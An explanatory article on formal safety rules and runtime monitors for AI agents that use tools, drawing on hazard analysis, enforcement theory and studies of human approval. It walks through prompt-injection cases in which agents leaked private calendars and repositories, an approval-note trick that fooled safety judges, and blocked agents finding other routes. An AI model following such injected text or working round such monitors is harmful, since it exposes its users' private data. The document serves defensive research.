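# Formal safety specifications for AI agents that use tools: hazard analysis, data-flow rules and tool-sequence rules

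## How AI agents use tools, and how safe tools combine into harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished a task. A formal safety specification for an agent is a rule about those actions that a program can check. For example, a rule might limit which data may reach which recipient, or require one action to follow another. Much of the case for such rules rests on a kind of failure in which each action looks acceptable and the software behind it works correctly, but the actions together cause harm.

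### The loop and the tools

On its own, a language model only produces text. If someone asks it to move a meeting, it can list the steps, but the user has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. With tools, software can carry out those steps instead. A tool is an outside function, and a tool call is the model's request to run it with certain arguments, such as a message's text and the recipient's address. Software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text it uses to compute its next output. At each step, the model either calls a tool or replies in words, and every tool result affects its later choices (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*).

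Tool results accumulate in the model's context. If the third call returns a confidential contract, its text is still there when the model writes the arguments of the ninth call, even if that call has nothing to do with contracts. By default, the context has no separate place for material that the model may use but must not repeat. It also mixes the user's instructions with whatever the tools have fetched from outside. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results. A harmful combination may be visible only in the trace, because no single call contains it.

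A general-purpose agent takes on an open-ended set of tasks with broad tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A task-specific agent, which Hong and colleagues call domain-specific, has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. For example, an airline's booking assistant may have tools to look up and refund tickets.

Most agents now find and call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and a `tools/call` request to use one. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, the model may discover and call tools by itself, but a human should always be able to deny a call. The standard has spread fast.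 In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server now has no built-in way to relate one call to the next. If a calendar and a mail service run on different servers, each server receives only the calls made to it. The software on the agent's side is the natural place to monitor the whole trace.

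### A leak without an attacker

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example of a task-specific agent with three tools. After each edit to a user's calendar, the agent resolves any scheduling conflict and tells the people affected.

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of a given event.
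- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

The user adds an event titled "STD treatment appointment" for the next day, from noon to one. The agent reads the calendar and finds a one-hour work meeting with a colleague, Bob, at noon. It asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then moves the meeting and sends a notification email that discloses the medical appointment.

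There is little to object to in any single call. The agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, the user approved the new time, and Bob needs to know about the change so that he doesn't come at noon. The harm arises because the appointment's title passes from the result of the first call, through the context, into the arguments of the last. It is natural to explain why a meeting moved, and the true explanation was in the context. The user's approval didn't prevent this because it covered the time of the meeting, not the wording of the email.

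Taking a tool away does not help much, because without `list_events` the agent cannot see conflicts, and without `send_email` it cannot notify the attendees. The agent can also do other damage with the same three tools. Doshi and colleagues mention rescheduling high-priority meetings and overwriting or deleting critical events.

The calendar agent is an illustration, but agents have also leaked data at real companies. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, September 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public repositories, the shared folders where programmers publish code. The images exposed customer records and unreleased features. Taking a screenshot to check one's work is harmless by itself, and so is uploading files to a repository, which is a large part of a coding agent's job.

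### The same combination with an attacker

Anyone who can put text in data an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, can try to steer the agent. If the model follows that text as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. It works because instructions and fetched data both reach the model as text in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell which text comes from someone with the authority to instruct it.

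A case from January 2026 resembles the calendar agent, but with an adversary. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the security company Miggo found that Google's assistant Gemini could leak its user's meetings, a flaw that has since been mitigated. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation whose description field contained instructions in plain language. These had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether a certain day was free, and Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation, to answer it. Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new event, according to TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data*. A calendar assistant has to be able to both read a calendar and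 create events.

The best-known case of this kind dates from May 2025, and Doshi and colleagues cite it as a motive for their work. It involves GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, where users can keep some repositories public and others private. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner described the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published by Invariant Labs, a security company that sells defences against such attacks. They set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anybody can file an issue, which is a bug report or request, on a public GitHub repository, and they filed one containing an injection. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces the text, which hardly looked like an attack. In it they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked the reader to read all the author's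 repositories and write a new chapter about the author.

The account's owner then asked an agent, Claude 4 Opus connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue and the private repositories, then created a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository that included details of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America, and a salary. The application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

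Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the server's code had no bug. The GitHub connection gave the owner's agent separate permissions to read private files and to publish in public, and no part of the system was responsible for checking whether the second should depend on the first. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the vulnerability by patching its server.

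GitHub added a partial defence in August 2025, when it announced that its MCP server would inspect the data in tool calls involving public repositories to catch secrets before they leak (GitHub, 2025). Scanning of this sort looks for credentials such as access tokens, which have a recognisable form, unlike a salary or a plan to emigrate.

The same thing happened a year later in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which lets a repository's owner describe a routine job in plain language and has an AI agent carry it out. In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed an attack on it called GitLost. The workflow Noma examined started whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and posted a comment in reply. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories,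 including private ones. The attack used a public issue containing instructions to read a private repository and post its contents. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that the agent posted the private README file in the public thread.

Expert Insights fairly calls the workflow misconfigured, since it had far more read access than it needed to answer issues. But GitHub had designed the product with prompt injection in mind. Its guidance called for minimal permissions and sent privileged write operations through separate, restricted jobs. The workflow existed to post comments, so it would have passed a check on whether it was allowed to post them. The Gemini and GitHub attacks were all demonstrations by security researchers, and they show that the leaks were possible, but not how often anyone has exploited them.

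Willison, a programmer who writes widely on the subject, calls the ingredients of the 2025 attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. It is a handy test for exposure to data theft. The calendar agent's leak to Bob needed only private data and a way to send it out, because the model made the mistake without any malicious instructions.

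### Feature interaction

Software engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. They call it feature interaction, which occurs when two features that are each correct and safe alone conflict in the same system. The textbook examples come from telephone networks. Suppose a household blocks outgoing calls to a certain number, and a friend's line forwards its calls to that number. If someone in the house dials the friend, the call reaches the blocked number, because the blocking feature checks only the number dialled. Both features work as designed, so testing each one alone would not reveal the conflict.

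Doshi and colleagues place agents in this tradition, and argue that the risk stems less from individual tool calls than from the way tools, data flows and contexts combine. The problem is harder for agents than it was for telephones. In a conventional program, the developer fixes in code which function can call which, so an engineer can at least list the combinations. An agent chooses its sequence of calls as it runs, based on a context that may include text written by a stranger. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with the number of tools, and MCP makes tools easy to add. With three tools there are 243 possible sequences of five calls, and with thirty there are 24.3 million, even ignoring the different arguments each call could take.

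The other difficulty is that the calendar agent lacks the kind of specification the telephone features had. An engineer could compare "never connect this household to that number" with what the network did and call the result a violation. The calendar agent has only an instruction to resolve conflicts and notify people. Because no written rule forbids revealing a medical appointment to Bob, the leak violates only common sense, which a program cannot check.

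### One rule for mistakes and attacks

Engineers usually treat the leak to Bob as a safety problem, meaning harm from faults and accidents, and the theft through Gemini as a security problem, meaning harm from an adversary. Hong and colleagues point out that the distinction lies in the source of the risk, not the wording of the rule. In their example, a shop requires approval for refunds above $50. An agent might break this rule by mistake or because a fraudster persuaded it to, and the shop loses the same amount either way.

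In the calendar example, too, a rule that no email may contain details of an event the recipient cannot access would stop both the careless message to Bob and an email requested by an injected instruction. The rule depends only on the content and the recipient, not on why the model wrote the email. This works only when the rule restricts the flow of data itself. A filter for medical words might catch the careless message, but an attacker who knew of the filter could have the agent spell the words differently.

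Doshi and colleagues propose a four-step method for deriving and enforcing such rules. Their five-page vision paper, written for the new-ideas track of a 2026 software engineering conference, includes a small formal model of the calendar agent but leaves a working enforcement system to future work. Developers first analyse the hazards of the whole system with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in fields such as aviation to find dangers in the interactions between parts. They then derive requirements from the harms that matter most, stating in ordinary language what the agent must or must not do. Next, they rewrite each requirement as a specification, which is a rule about data flows or the order of tool calls, precise enough for a program to check. Finally, a monitor outside the model intercepts every tool call and checks it against the specifications before it runs,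 so enforcement does not depend on whether the model follows its instructions.

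## What it means to guarantee that an agent will not do something

A monitor that checks every tool call before it runs can completely prevent some kinds of behaviour but can do nothing to stop others. Whether it can enforce a rule depends mostly on the rule's form, and building a better monitor does not remove this limit. Computer scientists developed the theory for ordinary programs from the late 1970s onwards, and several papers extended it to agents in 2026.

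### Traces, policies and bad prefixes

In the simplest case, a policy is a set of allowed traces. For example, a policy might forbid an assistant from sending any recipient more than $500 in a day. Whether a trace satisfies this policy depends only on what happens in that trace.

A prefix is the beginning of a trace, up to some step. It is a bad prefix if no continuation can make the trace comply. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier $300 in the morning and another $300 in the afternoon. Nothing it does afterwards can make the trace comply, because the policy limits what it sends and it has already sent $600.

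A policy is a safety property if every violation of it has a bad prefix. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P, there is a number n such that no trace beginning with the first n steps of x belongs to P. The spending limit is a safety property, and so is "never email anyone the details of an event they cannot open", since nobody can unsend the email. "Safety" is a technical term here and does not depend on how serious the harm is.

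A liveness property is a policy that every finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. For example, a policy might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. If the assistant has not confirmed a payment after a thousand steps, it could still do so at the next step, so no finite trace proves a violation.

Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay this invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment, which is a safety property, and requires a first, which is a liveness property. A theorem from the 1980s shows that every policy on single traces can be split this way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) takes this theorem as its starting point.

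### Soundness and transparency

A monitor can prevent violations by blocking every tool call, but then the agent can't use its tools. A useful definition of enforcement therefore needs two conditions, which *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) states for programs in general. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves unchanged any run that already obeys the policy.

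For the spending limit, soundness means that no recipient gets more than $500 in a day, and transparency means that the monitor never stops a transfer that stays within the limit. A monitor can satisfy only soundness by blocking every transfer, or only transparency by allowing every transfer. A claim that a monitor "prevents" something usually concerns soundness alone, so evaluating the monitor also requires knowing what it does to compliant runs.

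### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and halting it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has access only to the run so far, not to what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs. For a policy to be enforceable this way, whether a run is allowed must therefore depend on that run alone, and every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. The policy also cannot forbid the beginning of a run but allow the whole run, since the program might stop before reaching the steps that would make it acceptable. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

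Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states. It allows everything in the first state, "no file read". When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, "file read", and refuses every send from then on. This rule would make the calendar agent useless, because that agent always reads the calendar before it notifies anyone. The rule also works only if the term "send" covers every way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep in the system. The January 2026 attack on Gemini, for example, got information out through a new calendar event.

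Not every safety property is enforceable, either. The rule "confirm within ten minutes of paying" is a safety property, because any trace in which ten minutes pass after payment without a confirmation is a bad prefix. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the deadline is ten steps instead, the monitor can halt the program before the eleventh step, which avoids violating the rule even though the confirmation never happens.

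Ligatti and colleagues then considered stronger monitors called edit automata, which can suppress an action, insert one, or hold one back and release it later. In their example, a customer at a market takes apples and has to pay for them. The monitor holds back the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together, so nobody outside sees apples taken without payment. Over finite runs, an edit automaton can enforce any property of single traces by withholding all actions until the run so far complies.

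This extra power mostly disappears with agents. An agent needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, so if a monitor holds back a database query, the agent has no result to act on. Ligatti and colleagues found that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if it must pass on each action of a compliant run before it sees the next and if the program can attempt any sequence of actions. Some calls can still wait, though. For instance, a mail tool could keep drafts in an outbox until the task ends.

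### Which policies a gate can enforce on an agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts these results to agents whose actions may be irreversible and carry data such as amounts and addresses. Its monitor is a gate that checks each proposed call before it runs, along with the calls that have already taken effect, and then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked call has no effect and leaves no entry in the history of effects.

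For a cap of $500 per recipient per day, the gate keeps one running total for each pair of recipient and day. It allows a transfer of v dollars if spent + v ≤ 500. Here is one day with two suppliers, A and B:

| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total if allowed | Decision | Total stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to A | $200 | allow | $200 |
| $250 to A | $450 | allow | $450 |
| $100 to A | $550 | block | $450 |
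| $400 to B | $400 | allow | $400 |
| $50 to A | $500 | allow | $500 |

Each of these transfers is below $500, so a check on the size of single transfers would have allowed all five and let A receive $600. The gate is sound, because no stored total can exceed $500, and transparent, because it blocks only the transfer that would break the rule. But it enforces the rule exactly as written, so a fraudster who controls ten accounts can still receive $5,000 a day.

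Ray's main theorem generalises the example. It assumes that the gate gets correct answers to the policy's yes-or-no questions about a call. Under that assumption, a deterministic gate can enforce a policy both soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which prefixes are still good. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values and a set of counters, including one for each recipient or other key.

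One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the trace so far and refuses exactly those calls that would complete a bad prefix. Because the gate allows only calls that keep the trace good, a trace that starts good stays good for a run of any length. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026) says existing runtime monitors provide only "one-step or short-horizon guarantees". For safety properties, this limit comes from what those monitors track, since a gate with the right counters covers the whole run while checking one step at a time.

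The other direction explains why a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some forbidden infinite trace has no bad prefix, so every beginning of it could still grow into an allowed trace. Suppose an agent proposes the calls of that forbidden trace in order. Each call could still lead to an allowed trace, so a transparent gate has to allow it, and the gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace. Letting the gate decide partly at random or substitute other calls does not help.

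The payment that needs a confirmation is an example. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate must immediately allow or block it. Blocking it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it afterwards, but allowing it may let the money go without a confirmation. The calendar agent's duty to tell people about a moved meeting raises the same problem. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a gate on bookings can prevent a wrong booking but cannot force a right one, so the remaining failures are omissions.

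Developers could partly solve this problem with a stricter rule: after a payment, the gate blocks every action except the confirmation, much as Schneider proposed for a seller who has taken a customer's money. That rule is a safety property, but the agent can still comply by doing nothing after the payment. A single tool that pays and confirms in one operation would avoid the problem, if the payment system permits it.

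### Checking the rules themselves

A mistake in writing a rule may leave it unable to block anything, and someone who maintains a large set of rules will want to detect this. Ray proves that no program can do so for every rule if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so one can write a rule that blocks something only if a given program eventually halts, and no general method decides whether programs halt. A gate could still enforce such a rule step by step, even though no tool can check every rule in advance.

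The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each is compared only with fixed numbers, and the rule for one recipient never refers to another's total. For the spending cap, counted in whole dollars, every total above 500 behaves the same, so an analysis needs only the values from 0 to 500 and one more for "over the cap". All recipients follow the same rule independently, so analysing one is enough. The problem is then in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though the running time may grow exponentially. These restrictions still allow spending caps, quotas, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. They rule out a budget that refunds can replenish, because its counter has to go down.

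### When a model has to judge

Ray's theorem assumes that questions about each call are answered correctly. That is reasonable for amounts and addresses, but not for a rule such as "never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list". A program can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and in practice that decision is made by a trained model, which makes mistakes.

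Such a judge gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violating calls that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant calls that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any tolerated miss rate there is a lowest achievable false-block rate. No combination of judges or wrapper around them can achieve a lower rate from the same information. That would require better information, such as a record of where the text came from.

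Small miss rates also add up. If a gate has an independent 1% chance of missing each violation, and an agent attempts 20 violations in a run, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Conformal calibration can provide a limited guarantee even when the judge makes mistakes. The developer collects calls known to be violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough that the expected miss rate is at most δ/H, where δ is the tolerated chance of an unsafe run and H is the number of steps in a run. Adding up the risk over the steps gives a chance of at most δ for the whole run, whatever the distribution of the scores. If δ is 5% and a run has 20 steps, the target is 0.25% per step. Ray's procedure then needs at least 399 example violations, and with fewer it blocks every call.

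Ray tested 23 judges on 132 task descriptions from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Only 35 of the descriptions were violations. With a 5% target for a single step, the procedure fell back to making every judge block everything. At 10%, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked more than three quarters of the harmless items.

The certificate also assumes exchangeability, which means that the violations that occur in use and the collected ones must be as alike as if they were drawn at random from the same pool. An attacker has reason to break this assumption. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η per step by altering the text that the judge sees, the bound over H steps becomes δ + Hη. Ray added a 16-token note claiming administrator approval, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges at a fixed threshold. With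 η at 0.2, the certificate gives no guarantee for five steps because the bound has reached 100%.

### Rules that compare several runs

One trace has been enough to show a violation so far, but it may not be for confidentiality. The strongest common definition of confidentiality, non-interference, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. In the calendar example, Bob should receive the same message whether the private appointment is with a clinic or a bank. Any one trace contains only one of these cases, so it cannot show whether the message would have been different in the other.

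In one version that Clarkson and Schneider formalise, a system meets non-interference if, for every trace it can produce, it can also produce a trace with no secret inputs and the same public events. This is a condition on the whole set of traces, which they call a hyperproperty. Removing some of a system's possible traces can break such a condition. For example, a system might output 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. An observer who sees a 1 learns nothing certain about the secret, because the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks, although every trace it can still produce was acceptable before. Removing traces cannot break a policy on single traces, because it cannot create a forbidden trace.

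*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Two weeks might have the same free slots, but a busy hour is a confidential interview in one week and an ordinary meeting in the other. If the assistant offers Wednesday in the first week and Thursday in the second because of that difference, the reason the user is busy has influenced the offer, even though each offered slot is free.

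Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm will not detect any violation of this kind. Any single trace is consistent with itself, so it complies when examined alone, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

Monitors said to stop information flow therefore enforce something stricter, as Schneider noted. The ban on sending after reading is a crude example, and a finer one is to label private data and block any output computed from it. Labelling catches copying, as in the email to Bob, but causes some false alarms. It can also miss information revealed by which steps a program runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a program that sets a variable to "false" only if an account balance is low, then sends an email unless the variable is "false". When the balance is high, the program skips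 the first step, so a monitor that follows only executed steps has nothing to label, and the email reveals that the balance is high. According to Pandey and colleagues, closing this gap by tracking such dependencies means refusing nearly every disclosure made after the agent has read private context. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence at the tool boundary, therefore uses non-interference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

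### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

A deterministic guarantee holds in every run, provided that its stated assumptions are true. The spending gate, for example, assumes that every transfer passes through it, that the agent cannot alter the stored totals, that the clock is right, and that the bank moves the amount named in the call. None of these assumptions depends on how the model behaves, so a confused or manipulated model cannot break the guarantee.

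Garby and colleagues proved a deterministic guarantee about agents that behave partly at random. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. Because language models pick their words partly at random, the theorem guarantees that secrets do not change the probability of any public outcome, leaving aside what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. They also ran an agent written in the language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two successes are consistent with the theorem, which covers only flows that the labels forbid, while the benchmark counts any attack that achieved its goal.

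A statistical guarantee limits the probability of a violation under stated assumptions about how errors arise. Ray's certificate is one example, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute another for rules that depend on several unreliable tools. In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

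If these events are independent, A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, A contributes 0.1 with no overlap with B, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would allow the email under the first calculation and stop it under the second. The gap can be much larger when the same redaction tool runs twice. The second run seems to cut the failure rate from 10% to 1%, but if the tool misses the same passage both times, the rate is still 10%.

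Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on the risk that holds however the errors are correlated. They assume that attackers cannot change the tools' failure rates, which is doubtful for a classifier that reads text written by an attacker. The bound also approaches 100% in long runs that merge many files, and someone has to describe in advance what each tool does to the data. In their tests on agent traces, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the threshold. But they generated the error probabilities at random, so the tests show that the calculation works, but don't measure how many real leaks it would stop.

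A measured failure rate describes only what happened in a test. Ray ran an agent through 949 attacked tasks, and the attacks succeeded 45 times without a gate and 4 times with one. The gate blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the gate, 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate, because a blocked agent tries something else. Testing a judge on fixed examples cannot reveal that effect.

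An agent that never fails in testing may still fail in use. By the formula that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for their tools, zero failures in 300 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at Ray's rate of 4 in 949, 500 independent attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success.

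## Why approving tool calls one at a time gives no guarantee

Most agent products control tools by deciding on each call as it comes up. A permission rule allows or forbids the tool, a person clicks "allow", or a second model judges whether the call looks safe. Doshi and colleagues argue that human confirmation and model-based judges can make harm rarer but cannot rule it out. Spelled out, the case against approving calls one at a time needs four claims:

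1. Some harms are properties of a sequence of calls or a flow of data, not of a single call.
2. A check that receives only one call and its arguments cannot tell a harmful sequence from a harmless one.
3. The people who approve calls do not reliably supply the missing judgement.
4. Models that judge calls reduce harm but miss some of it, and a persistent attacker can search for what they miss.

### How much harm lies in a single call

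The calendar agent's leak to Bob and the GitHub attacks each arise from a combination of calls. But many harms come from a single call. For example, an agent can delete a production database in one call, and a check on that call could stop it.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes guardrails, verified with the proof checker Lean, that stopped some calls a program could judge on their own and others it could judge only from earlier events. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the guardrails stopped 551 calls as invalid, for example because they named an unknown tool or lacked a required field. A program can detect these using only the call and a description of the agent's tools. Another 572 calls failed on authorisation. Of these, 268 acted on something the customer did not own, which a program can check by looking up the owner, and 338 changed a record without the customer's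 confirmation, which it can check only from what happened earlier. A further 411 calls broke rules about order, mostly because the agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record.

So single calls account for a large share of the violations on this benchmark, and most requirements that a program can enforce need only simple checks. But the benchmark counts breaches of a written policy, and single calls may account for a different share of real harm.

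How developers divide up the tools also matters. A command line lets an agent read a secret file and post it to a website in a single call. By contrast, the calendar agent could have a tool that takes an event and a new time and sends the guests a fixed message, so the model couldn't use it to tell them why the meeting moved.

### Two traces with the same last call

Suppose the calendar agent's user has an event called "Northwind call" at noon, which overlaps a budget review with Bob. The two possible traces below contain the same user messages.

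| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Returns both events. Bob is a guest at the Northwind call. | Returns both events. Only the finance director is a guest at the Northwind call. |
| `update_event` | Moves the budget review to 3 pm | Moves the budget review to 3 pm |
| `send_email` | Tells Bob that the review moves to 3 pm because of the Northwind call | Tells Bob that the review moves to 3 pm because of the Northwind call |

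In trace A, Bob already knows about the Northwind call, so the email is harmless. In trace B, the call concerns a confidential takeover, and the email reveals it to him.

A deterministic check that receives only the last call must return the same verdict for both traces, because that call is identical in both. Allowing the email lets through the leak in trace B, and blocking it stops a harmless message in trace A, so the check cannot be both sound and transparent. A more capable model in the same place would have the same problem, because its input would still be the same for both traces. A check that decided partly at random would block both emails with equal probability.

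The check lacks the guest list, which was in the result of the first call. It could query the calendar itself, but then it would no longer be checking the call alone. It would also need a record that the words "Northwind call" came from a calendar event.

Pandey and colleagues measured a related failure in a running agent. In their synthetic calendar task, the user consents to a limited amount of disclosure, but a series of individually permitted actions can exceed that limit. An agent using the model Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action separately with the declared purpose, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that kept a running total of disclosure prevented all the failures and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. How often the failure occurs depends on the model, since an agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded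 the limit even without a guard.

A second test by Pandey and colleagues distinguishes whether models fail to catch unsafe steps because they lack information or because they lack ability. Nine language models judged, one at a time, the steps of the scheduling assistant whose choice of free slot depends on why its user is busy. Eight of the nine never blocked a step. When the models could compare two runs side by side, eight flagged the difference in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17.

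### Confinement and the confused deputy

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar problem in operating systems. A customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data can restrict it to the files it needs, but the program may still pass their contents to its owner. It might do this through the bill, for instance, since the owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the bill's format can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To close such legitimate channels completely, Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program puts into them. The calendar agent's email is also a legitimate channel, because the agent needs permission to use it, but that permission does not specify what the email may contain.

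Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. Administrators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, then let it overwrite the billing records.

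Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own capability only to write the statistics.

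An agent that obeys a stranger's GitHub issue is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The agent uses the owner's permission to read private repositories for the stranger's purpose, and each request passes its check because the agent does have that permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends Hardy's term "confused deputy" to any harmful combination of permitted actions.

### What people approve

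A person who follows the whole session may have context that a check on one call lacks. The calendar user, for example, may well know that Bob is not a guest at the Northwind call. If users read every request carefully, approving calls one at a time might work.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this kind of approval as the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. The new default, auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt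 changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that a tester approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester refused.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, which could explain some of the drop. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

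Data from ordinary use support this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The lower approval rate for plans suggests that users do refuse some requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is dangerous.

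Many users also avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so those rules permit nearly as much as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

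Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published to justify a change to its own product. The testers had nothing at stake in the code, and a developer guarding a real production database might well read more carefully. The published results omit how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked. On the other hand, the testers only had to spot a danger visible in a single command, which is easier than noticing a harmful combination of commands that each look acceptable. The experiment did not test whether they would notice such combinations.

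Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

People can do considerably better when prompts are clear and few. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading recent bank transactions. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. The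 study took only about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about a long working day.

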